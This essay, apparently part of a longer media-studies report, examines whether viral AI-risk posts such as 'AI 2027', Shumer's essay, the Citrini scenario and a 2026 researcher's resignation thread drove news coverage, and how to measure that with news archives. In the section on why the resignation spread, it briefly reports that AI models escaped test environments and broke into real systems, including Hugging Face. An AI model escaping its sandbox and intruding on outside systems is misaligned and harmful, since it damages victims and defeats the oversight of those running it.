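Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put their scenario online on April 3, 2025. The same day, the New York Times published Roose's article about it, and Dwarkesh Patel released a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger.

The article could not have been a reaction to the website, even if the website went live first. Roose had already interviewed the authors and asked for the opinion of Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who had reviewed the report and wasn't impressed. Kokotajlo's group must have shown its work to Roose, and either Roose or the group must have shown it to Farhadi, before the public could see any of it. Comparing only publication times could therefore wrongly count this as a case of online content leading the news.

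A source commonly gives a reporter a document early, often under an embargo, which means the reporter agrees not to publish before a set time. The reporter gets days to read the document and find critics without worrying that a rival will publish first. The source gets a story in a major newspaper on the day it most wants visitors to its page. The two then publish at about the same time, in an order that reflects their agreement.

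Whatever prompted the article happened before the post, so the article would have run even if the scenario had attracted no attention on X that morning. The influence may even have gone the other way, since some of the people who discussed "AI 2027" on its first day had presumably read about it in the Times.

Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo six weeks after the launch, by which time the scenario had many readers of its own. The website's popularity and the earlier article in Douthat's own newspaper could each have led to the interview. Trippenbach and colleagues class the press attention to "AI 2027" as short-term and doubt that it turned into public engagement, because most people have a poor intuitive grasp of the exponential growth on which the scenario depends. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 raises the same timing problem as the Douthat interview, because the Wall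 Street Journal had an exclusive on it.

### Shumer's essay

Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) on X before the press picked it up. New York magazine's profile, reposted by QOSHE as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), says he posted it on Tuesday, February 10, though one copy of the post is dated February 9. Fortune published its version at 9:22 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, February 11, which was less than a day and a half later if the magazine is right, or at most two and a half days later if the earlier date is. Shumer says he first wrote the text for his parents over Super Bowl weekend.

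The essay had more than 20 million views within 24 hours, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article from that week. TBPN Digest put the figure at 50 million on Wednesday. It was 73 million by Thursday morning, and Lichtenberg put it at 85 million at the end of the month, so about six-sevenths of those views came within two or three days.

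New York magazine warned that X's view counts are not always reliable, and a view does not mean that anybody read all 5,000 words. The technology writer Om Malik, who started and stopped a dozen times, was sure that very few people had finished the essay, as he wrote in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026). This hardly mattered to newsrooms, because the view count was itself newsworthy. New York identified Shumer in its headline as the "Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post."

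The direction of influence also quickly becomes unclear. At least 60 million of the 85 million views came after the first day. By then Fortune had republished the essay and Inc. had covered it. Shumer also appeared on CNBC, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. The post was successful before the coverage, but the coverage may well have brought in part of its later audience.

Stock prices cannot easily explain Fortune's decision to run the essay, because the market fell the day after the essay appeared. On Thursday, February 12, the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, its second-worst day since Thanksgiving, as investors sold shares of companies that AI might hurt, according to a Fortune market report (2026). The software company AppLovin lost 19.7% despite a better profit than analysts had expected. The fall could have encouraged only later stories.

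Unease about AI had been building for longer than that. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces a series of falls in technology shares to January 30, when Anthropic released tools for tasks such as sales and marketing. Shumer's readers and Fortune's editors had been hearing about vulnerable companies for a week and a half, so it is hard to know how well the same text would have done in a quieter month.

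### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday, February 22, Van Geelen's firm, Citrini Research, posted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which it had developed with Alap Shah. The post is written as if from June 2028, after AI's success has ruined the economy. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. The authors called this "a scenario, not a prediction."

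Van Geelen and others had made the argument before. He told a podcast in April 2025 that a sword of Damocles hung over white-collar workers, but this time the argument drew more attention. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, counted 24.4 million views on X. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gave a lower figure of 16 million and described it as the number of people who had read the scenario, though a view count doesn't show how many people read a post. Both figures are far below Shumer's, but the readers included investors who could act within hours on what they read.

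The timing of the first stories suggests that online popularity, rather than Monday's 821-point (1.7%) fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, turned the newsletter into news. *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026) had summarized the scenario for the financial press by 10:34 a.m. that day. *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the first article from a large newsroom, followed in Fortune at 11:30, no more than a day and a half after the post. Both articles presented the scenario as viral, and Lichtenberg did not mention that day's market.

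Steve Sosnick, a market strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, described the day's trading in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026), posted at 12:56 p.m. The S&P 500 had opened almost flat and risen briefly before fears about AI took hold, and people were naming Citrini's report as the immediate cause. Sosnick had never heard of the firm before that day and, unable to read the report, relied on news articles about it.

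If other traders were in the same position, the press helped cause the fall in share prices. The post led to articles, traders read about the post in them, some sold, and the fall gave journalists a much bigger story. Nobody has measured how many traders learned of the scenario from the news and how many from X or Substack. Counting that Monday's posts and articles and comparing them with share prices would not show this loop.

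Reporters also disagreed about whether Citrini had moved the market. At 4:29 p.m. DePorre (2026), a columnist for TheStreet Pro, called the scenario the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg named it as the trigger, according to Hwang in DigitalToday. The Wall Street Journal, excerpted by Slashdot (2026), wrote that it had helped trigger the drop. But the AP's market report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), did not mention Citrini. Choe began with President Trump's weekend decision to raise new tariffs from 10% to 15%, then turned to worries about AI. He linked the 9.8% fall in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike's shares to a new Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in code.

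The pattern of losses gives some support to those who blamed Citrini. Delivery and payment companies fell along with software companies, and Citrini had described how AI agents would take business from DoorDash and avoid the fees that Visa and Mastercard collect. DoorDash lost 6.6%, which a tariff on imports explains poorly. On the other hand, as Sosnick pointed out, investors had spent the previous two weeks selling one supposedly doomed industry after another, from software to insurance brokers, wealth managers, real estate and logistics. They might have sold payment companies next even without the report. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, said only that the report may have played a role, since it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

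Journalists could report that traders believed a piece of fiction had caused the Dow to fall 800 points without establishing whether it had, and that belief made a better story than the scenario alone. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Shah admitted to Bloomberg that the reaction was larger than the authors had expected, a remark Greenberg repeated in *How Dangerous Is This Market?* The market reaction gave newsrooms a reason to report, but mainly in the second wave of coverage, which was larger and included outlets that might have ignored a newsletter.

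The story lasted the week because other people kept adding to it. On Thursday afternoon, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the trading firm had published a rebuttal, which asked why demand for software engineers was up 11% on the year if AI was so destructive. The same day, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut 40% of its staff, citing "intelligence tools," and Shumer returned to X to call it one of the first major examples of layoffs driven by AI. February's essays did get follow-ups, which Porto complains are missing from AI reporting, but most came from companies and commentators with something new to announce.

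Fortune alone published at least six pieces about the two essays or in reply to them between February 11 and 28. One was a commentary by Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who called Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Critics who wanted fewer people to take the essay seriously also helped keep it in the news.

### What follows for online influence

The two letters of 2023 offer little support for the idea that online content sets the news agenda, because the organizers' choice of signatories and their contacts in the press explain most of the coverage. Both are part of agenda building. The internet played a smaller role, since a web page makes it quicker to collect signatures and easier for a reporter to link to the text. Bertrand Russell got similar coverage without it in July 1955, when he held a press conference in London to present a manifesto against nuclear war that Albert Einstein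 had signed shortly before his death.

Researchers who don't identify coordinated launches can mistake well-organized campaigns for influential posts. A researcher who matches posts to articles by date would count "AI 2027" as a quick success for online content, even though a reporter received the scenario before its launch. To correct for this, the researcher could leave out the launch-day article, or date the scenario from the day the reporter received it, and then check whether continued discussion online led to further stories.

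The Shumer and Citrini essays are better examples of online content setting the news agenda. Both succeeded online first, which gave journalists something to report, an essay to reprint and a scenario to rebut. It is less certain that they changed how much attention newsrooms gave to AI and jobs overall. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) noted that technologists and economists had been having these arguments for some time before they began to get more attention. With share prices already falling and Block about to cut its staff, newspapers would have written about AI and employment that month anyway. The essays gave them specific texts to argue over and probably led them to publish some stories sooner.

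People remember the two essays because they succeeded, and hardly anyone outside finance has heard of Unicus's January forecast. A fair estimate of posts' influence would have to include the failures, including essays with millions of views that no newspaper covered. Both successful essays were also about jobs and money. The extinction statement and "AI 2027" dealt with far worse outcomes, but each had a New York Times reporter ready on the first day, so neither shows whether a warning of extinction would have reached newspapers through online popularity alone.

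## The resignation post of September 2026 and earlier warnings that spread less

Jacob Coxon's resignation post warned of extinction and got about twice as many views on X as Shumer's essay about jobs. But the launch was coordinated, and The Wall Street Journal had its story ready before anyone on X had seen the post, so the post's popularity can explain only the coverage that came later. The post is therefore at most a partial example of an extinction warning getting into the newspapers because it was popular online. There was no such example in February.

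### Tuesday evening to Sunday

Coxon was 27 and researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and, he told Axios' *Scoop*, four months at Anthropic. On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, he published a thread of seven posts on X. According to the timestamp encoded in its identification number, the first post was created at 8:04 p.m. in New York (5:04 p.m. in California).

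Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces several of his posts, including one in which he said that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and that executives choose milder words for the press. In the sixth post, he suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

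*I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), repeats skeptics' finding that the Journal published its exclusive at about 7:46 p.m. in New York, 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects Coxon had also told advocacy groups of his plan and asked them to spread the post. Lambert offers no proof of this and considers it normal practice. He also thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread.

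During the night, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), a story on the technology site The Next Web, included Hubinger's reply in its summary. The story was published at 3:33 a.m. New York time, seven and a half hours after the thread.

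Larger newsrooms followed on Wednesday. At 10:35 a.m. Fortune published Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. It also cited a second Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried. The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) the same day. By 5:23 p.m. PBS had posted an Associated Press story, Huamani's (2026) *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

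Coxon gave interviews throughout, and besides Axios he spoke to TIME and WIRED, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which also noted that he acquired a Wikipedia article on Wednesday. On Thursday Gonzales (2026) based another story, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, on the WIRED interview. Coxon had also appeared on CNN by early that afternoon, when Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) carried a picture of him on Anderson Cooper's program. At the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing AI development and then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but much less about the remedy, because Amodei's essay ruled out a halt to training.

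The Inquirer and the AP both attributed Coxon's warning to his posts, and the AP reported how widely the posts had spread. This is some evidence that newsrooms that had no arrangement with him found the story through X, but an editor could also have learned of the resignation from the Journal and then quoted the public thread rather than a competitor's exclusive.

### Counting the views

The reported number of views rose with almost every article. The overnight figure in ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for marketing staff, comes from the entertainment site Deadline. The figure for Thursday comes from Forlini's (2026) Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

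| Time (New York) | Reported views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Night of September 8–9 | Nearly 76 million | ContentGrip, citing Deadline |
| Wednesday, September 9 | More than 115 million | Axios |
| Thursday, September 10, 4:24 p.m. | More than 150 million | Forlini |
| Sunday, September 13 | 169 million | paddo |

The post got at least 88% of the views it had by Sunday within 44 hours of being published. It kept gaining views after that, but far more slowly.

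X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so a person who sees it on a phone and later on a laptop can count twice. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but she was counting views as people. Her figure was also well above Deadline's, perhaps because the two newsrooms checked the counter at different times.

Other figures count users' actions. By Sunday the first post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. These numbers are still very large for a researcher almost nobody had heard of on Tuesday afternoon, and reporters could see them while deciding whether to write a story.

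### How a surge of coverage feeds itself

A media storm is a sudden, large and sustained surge of coverage of one subject across many outlets. *Media-Hype* (2005), by the Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman, describes how such surges grow, using Dutch coverage of "senseless violence" as its case. A surge starts with a key event, such as a killing that shocks the country. Newsrooms imitate one another's coverage of it and lower their threshold for related stories, so an assault that would have got a paragraph a month earlier gets a headline because it resembles the killing. Politicians and experts react, and newsrooms report their reactions, which provokes more reactions.

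The coverage of Coxon fits this description well. Fortune alone published four articles in under 30 hours: Nolan's report, an AP story, an article on why the post had spread and Forlini's commentary on what it lacked. The AP's reporting also grew. The version PBS posted on Wednesday was mostly about Coxon and the companies. By Thursday morning, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) also included the agreement of two Anthropic employees, a senator's response and an appeal for AI safeguards by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. One would expect such additions as reactions accumulate, although PBS may have shortened the earlier version.

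Some related items would have had trouble getting coverage in an ordinary week. Fortune and Gizmodo both mentioned that the country singer Sheryl Crow had told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained "p(doom)," the name researchers have used for years for their estimates of the probability of extinction.

Joe Rogan almost certainly recorded his podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo before the media storm over Coxon's resignation began. Interconnects reports that the episode came out on the same day as the resignation, and Coxon posted in the evening, while Rogan's interviews last hours. ContentGrip nevertheless describes the interview as part of a second stream of coverage that Coxon made easier to enter.

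Vasterman's criteria are qualitative. He looks for a sudden rise in coverage after a key event, more reports of similar incidents without an increase in the incidents themselves, and a large share of stories about reactions. The first and third are plainly present here. The second is harder to judge, because AI systems had caused more serious incidents that summer, and some of the increased attention was a response to them.

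Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave set numerical thresholds in *Two Faces of Media Attention* (2014). They too explain storms by imitation and lowered thresholds, and they count a surge as a storm if it meets three conditions:

- coverage of the subject grows by at least 150% from one week to the next, to two and a half times its earlier level;
- the surge lasts at least a week;
- the subject takes up at least a fifth of all coverage in that time.

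Coverage of Coxon passes the first test automatically because there was none the week before, but coverage of AI risk as a whole might not, since newspapers were already writing about the summer's incidents. The result of the second test is close. News about the post was still appearing on Sunday, five days later, when Amodei spoke to CNN, and a Senate briefing on AI was due the following Wednesday.

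The third criterion is the difficult one, because on a front page with six stories a day, a fifth of the week's stories is at least nine. No published count shows any major newspaper giving Coxon, or AI risk as a whole, that much space that week. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, confirms only that the resignation registered as an event. The episode had the mechanism of a media storm, but it may well have been too small to qualify as one by Boydstun and her colleagues' standard.

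### Four earlier warnings

In the article on why the post spread, Lichtenberg observed that more senior people had been saying similar things since 2023. The most famous was Geoffrey Hinton, whose fears the New York Times reported when he left Google. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril." In July 2026 employees of several AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

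| Warning | Form | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Newspaper interview | No comparable view count |
| Leike, May 2024 | Thread on X | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Letter on X | About 1 million views at first, later more than 7 million |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Open letter | More than 1,100 signatures, later more than 1,300 |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Thread on X and newspaper exclusive | 169 million views |

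Articles about Coxon usually report about 1 million views for Sharma's resignation letter. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, citing Forbes, dates that figure to the afternoon of the day he resigned, and journalists seem to have kept repeating it. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million. By the later figure, Coxon's post had about 24 times as many views as Sharma's letter, rather than 169 times, and Sharma had more views than Leike.

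Hinton reached people mainly through newspapers and television, so his warning does not belong on this scale. It was still a standard reference three years later. It spread less on one platform, but it is unproven that it spread less among the public as a whole.

The messages also differed more than the comparisons suggest. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and paddo writes of the "same warning." But Leike's best-known line accused one company of bad priorities. Sharma wrote about a series of connected crises, made no specific accusation and planned to study poetry. Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan Laughs Off The AI Executive That Quit* gives an idea of the reaction to the letter. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, gave a date and named two companies. An editor could put that in a headline without explanation, which was not true of Sharma's letter.

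### What was different in September

People who tried to explain why the post spread pointed to five factors besides its message: agreement from current staff, the equity Coxon gave up, recent security incidents, hostility to data centers, and the arranged newspaper story.

paddo makes the case for the first. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, whereas this time Hubinger, Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, said that Coxon was right or broadly accurate, which turned one man's claim into a "disclosure." Axios likewise judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive." The timing allows it, since Hubinger replied within hours and most of the views came later.

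The contrast with earlier cases is overstated, because those warnings also drew public responses from insiders. When Leike left OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do, although he conceded much less than Hubinger did. Over a thousand insiders backed the July letter, several of them far more senior than Hubinger, yet it did not spread widely overnight. Hubinger may also have replied because the thread was already spreading, in which case his support was partly a result of its success. An hourly record of views before and after his reply would help show how much the reply contributed.

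Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). This made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company before its stock market listing, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Axios published the detail as a scoop when the post already had more than 115 million views, so it can't have caused the first night's surge, though it may have kept the story going and got him a friendlier hearing.

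Coxon credits the security incidents. Asked by WIRED why his warning had drawn so much attention, he said it was "basically a question of timing." That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini thinks the attack gave people a concrete example of AI doing what would be a crime if a human did it. This plausibly explains why a warning in September would spread further than the same one in 2024, but not why the July letter, which came soon after the first escape, spread less than a post several weeks later.

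Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers, which were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Several polls found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 71% or more opposed having one built nearby. Surveys found 77% worried about higher electricity rates. On this account, people who were already angry with the industry were ready to believe the worst about it.

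The link is looser than with the hacks, because someone may object to a data center over the electricity bill and still find extinction far-fetched. Nobody has shown that opponents of data centers were especially likely to share the post. The dates are also a problem, because Shumer's essay drew some 85 million views even though he posted it within about a day of Sharma's resignation, in the month when opinion was only beginning to turn. A large audience for alarming posts about AI therefore existed by February, but Sharma's letter did not reach it.

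The newspaper exclusive gave the story a respectable source from the start, and the accounts that shared the thread gave it early readers. No one has reported a similar arrangement for Leike or Sharma. Hinton and the "AI 2027" group did have one, but neither drew attention on this scale on X, so an early story in a leading newspaper does not by itself explain the 169 million views.

None of the five conditions was unique to Coxon, though the combination may have been. With only five warnings to compare, there is no way to work out how much each condition contributed. The choice of cases adds to the problem, because Lichtenberg and paddo started from a major success and asked what was unusual about it. Any success has unusual features, and with only one such case, each feature will seem to explain it.

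As with February's essays, the evidence leaves out the warnings that were forgotten. Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI in 2024 and called for more accountability, and The Deep Dive mentions her departure in one sentence. Testing paddo's explanation would require a list of every researcher who left an AI company with a public warning, showing which of them had colleagues' support before their posts spread. If several supported warnings had drawn almost no attention, the explanation would look much weaker. The list would also show whether Coxon's audience was exceptional or whether one warning in every few dozen spreads widely for no reason anyone could have seen beforehand.

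### A prepared audience or a lucky post

Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground, because they held the attention only of people who already cared about AI risk and then faded. Lambert argues that by September the hacks and AI's advances in mathematics had made the public more receptive, so an ordinary resignation spread widely. On this view, some other warning would have spread soon if Coxon's had not.

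The alternative gives more weight to chance. Lichtenberg raises it with the idea of an availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in 1999. People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Once enough people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, the danger seems more plausible, and people talk about it even more.

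Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two forces that drive such cascades. The first is informational, in that people who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence. The second is reputational, in that people express concern, or keep their doubts to themselves, to stay on good terms with those around them. A true warning can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, so the number of people alarmed by Coxon's post doesn't show whether he is right.

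The informational part fits readers of X, who see a running total under each post and mostly cannot judge a claim about superintelligence for themselves. The reputational part fits less well, at least in the press, where mockery and criticism appeared within two days. Gizmodo called Coxon a "doomlord" in a headline.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, instead saw a "preference cascade," in which people who already hold a view privately start to voice it once they see others doing so. This would apply more to the staff of the AI companies than to the public, and it may explain why Marks and Benton spoke up after Hubinger. But a preference cascade requires a hidden belief, and this one was not well hidden. Hinton had publicly put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, and more than a thousand people had signed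 the July letter.

In a 2006 experiment now known as Music Lab, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured how much chance affects which songs succeed. They built a website where about 14,000 people, most of them recruited through a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. Other participants entered one of eight separate "worlds," where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so if appeal alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in each.

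They did not. Seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, and it made the winners harder to predict. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of the 48 among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. When Salganik and his colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity in a second version of the experiment, success became even more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

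X resembles the second version because it displays counts and tends to show people posts that are already getting a response. A few early shares can therefore matter a great deal, and Coxon had three within 15 minutes. In another "world" with the same hacks, data centers and public mood, his thread might have stopped at 5 million views, and Sharma's might have reached 100 million.

The analogy with Music Lab has limits. Its participants downloaded free songs, which risked nothing and implied no belief about the world, while a newspaper that runs a story about extinction risks its reputation. They also had no editors, press exclusives or senior colleagues to influence them. Most importantly, nobody knows how Coxon's post would have ranked among people who saw it without engagement counts. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the resignation posts of Leike, Sharma, Coxon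 and some forgotten colleagues, with names and numbers removed, and asking which they would share. If Coxon's came far ahead, luck would explain less of its spread.

A blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offers a rough comparison. He published it on Sunday, September 6, two days before Coxon's thread, and wrote about AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. According to Nolan, Pachocki called a race toward such systems risky and favored both voluntary slowing and binding rules. He far outranked Coxon and had the same audience, which still remembered the same recent hacks. Yet the articles on Coxon mention his post as background. His cautious wording, the lack of a resignation, or luck might explain the difference, but a prepared audience can't, because both posts had one.

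The two explanations work best together. The summer's events probably raised the chance that some warning would spread very widely, and made a larger peak possible than in 2023 or 2024. Coxon's blunt wording, Hubinger's reply and chance events in the first few hours did much more to determine which warning spread and whether it drew 30 million views or 169 million. Someone planning the next resignation could copy Coxon's wording but could not reproduce the chance events that affected how far the post spread.

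### Panic or news

Some journalists thought their colleagues were too impressed by the post. Axios called the reaction an "online panic," set off when millions of people discovered a debate that researchers had been having for years. Taylor Lorenz, who covers technology and online culture, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear," and predicted that such generalities would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, AI correspondent at Puck, said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he revealed no private information about either company.

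Krietzberg is right about the thread, and Coxon's interviews bear him out. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in the future. Forlini, who was more sympathetic, complained that he had supplied no emails or screenshots and nothing that a regulator could act on. (She overlooked the temporary ban in his sixth post, though he had left its details open.)

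The belief was not new either. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure, which caused a stir, was close to that 10%. It was also a personal estimate, not based on any experiment or record of past cases.

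The reply is that the warnings were news because of who gave them. Readers may reasonably dismiss a survey of anonymous academics, or a chief executive who could be advertising. It is harder to dismiss a company's head of alignment science when he says, while still employed there, that it has no clear plan for making superintelligence safe. Forlini, who rejected the harshest criticism of Coxon, thought the public needed to hear from credible insiders and that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak. Marks's remark that senior staff were the most worried was also new to most readers, and it concerns something outsiders cannot easily investigate.

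That justifies reporting both what Hubinger said and what he meant. Queally (2026) quotes a clarification, apparently Hubinger's own, that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Someone who saw only a headline saying that AI "could kill us all" might well have thought it meant the chatbot on their phone. Lambert, who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, would have preferred a debate about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The summer's hacks were a better subject than Coxon's thread for reporters who wanted evidence of specific failures. Lambert notes that OpenAI did not know about some of the hacks for weeks.

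## How to test whether online attention leads the news

Case histories such as Coxon's can show how one post reached the newspapers. They can't show whether newspapers generally write more about AI risk after people have discussed it online, because nobody writes case histories of weeks when little happened. To test that, researchers measure online discussion and news coverage daily or hourly for months, then check whether a rise in one tends to come before a rise in the other. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the problems come from the data.

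### Building the series

Building a time series of news coverage starts with a list of outlets. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared election coverage on credible and less credible news sites in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, using headlines from archived copies of the sites' home pages. They dropped sites that the archive had copied on fewer than half the days, which left 443 for 2016 and 805 for 2020. To avoid mistaking more frequent archiving for more coverage, they also weighted the copies so that a site archived ten times in a day counted no more than one archived once.

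Reprints can inflate a broad count of news articles. When two hundred local sites carry the same Associated Press story, they add two hundred articles to the count, although only one newsroom reported it. A short list of outlets with their own AI reporters is better for studying what influences journalists.

The choice of keywords matters even more. On the first day, The Next Web, Fortune, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the AP ran stories about Coxon's warning, and none of the four headlines contained "AI risk," "superintelligence" or "extinction." Searching the full text finds more, but each term brings in a different set of articles. "AI risk" turns up pieces on insurance and corporate compliance, and misses articles that use "the dangers of AI" instead. "Superintelligence" brings in business news about organizations with the word in their names, such as Meta's Superintelligence Labs. "Extinction"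 alone brings in articles about dinosaurs and endangered species. Requiring "AI" nearby helps, though an article about using AI to count endangered animals would still get through.

The resulting series would probably also differ in shape. "AI risk" would likely appear at a fairly steady rate, while "extinction" in connection with AI would likely stay near zero apart from spikes such as those of May 2023 and September 2026, so a test on the second series would depend on a handful of days. Vocabulary can also differ between media. If people on X write "p(doom)" for years before newspapers adopt the term, X will appear far ahead in a search for it, even if newspapers were covering the same fear in other words.

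Researchers can check a search by reading a sample of articles and calculating the search's recall (the share of relevant articles it finds) and precision (the share of its finds that are relevant). *Appendix B* (2022), a supplement to an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, did this for six topics in coverage of China, and the scores differed by topic. Good scores for "Huawei" are therefore weak evidence that a search for "superintelligence" will work. Chen and colleagues compared their software's labels with those of paid volunteers and dropped rare topics on which the two often disagreed, such as housing and agriculture. Automated classifiers can now replace keyword lists, but they need the same checking. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) announces a review that discusses this change.

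A series can record the number of matching articles or their share of everything published. Newsrooms publish less at weekends, so the number of AI stories drops every Saturday even if editors are just as interested in the subject. A share avoids this problem, but it falls when a war breaks out, even if newspapers run as many AI stories as before. It is worth running the test with both measures.

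### Where the numbers come from

Media Cloud is a free archive of online news that a nonprofit runs with two American universities. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive holds more than 1.8 billion stories and that about 26,000 sources still supply new ones. For any search and any set of outlets, the archive gives the number of matching stories per day and their share of the outlets' output. Stories appear in the archive roughly a day after publication.

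The archive's total volume has fallen since 2022, and Bermejo and colleagues are unsure why. They suspect that websites have tightened their controls on automated collection because of generative AI, or that fewer sites offer the feeds through which the archive finds new stories. The number of AI articles in the archive could therefore fall even while newspapers were publishing more of them. Measuring AI articles as a share of all archived articles solves this problem only if the missing articles covered AI about as often as the ones that remain, and a newspaper with a paywall and a technology desk probably covers it more often.

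GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is also free and has finer timing. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, lists the 15-minute updates among GDELT's main strengths. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, the search tool covers news in 65 languages through machine translation and normally reports shares of coverage. It uses 15-minute steps for searches that span less than 72 hours, hourly steps up to a week and daily steps beyond that, so researchers who want months of hourly data must combine many short searches. Users can also require a word to appear several times in an article, which filters out passing mentions. Bermejo and colleagues note that GDELT has problems with duplicates and misclassification.

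GDELT's smoothing option averages a series over up to 30 time steps, which moves peaks later, sometimes by days or weeks. If a researcher smoothed the news series but not the posts, the posts could appear to lead the news only because of the smoothing.

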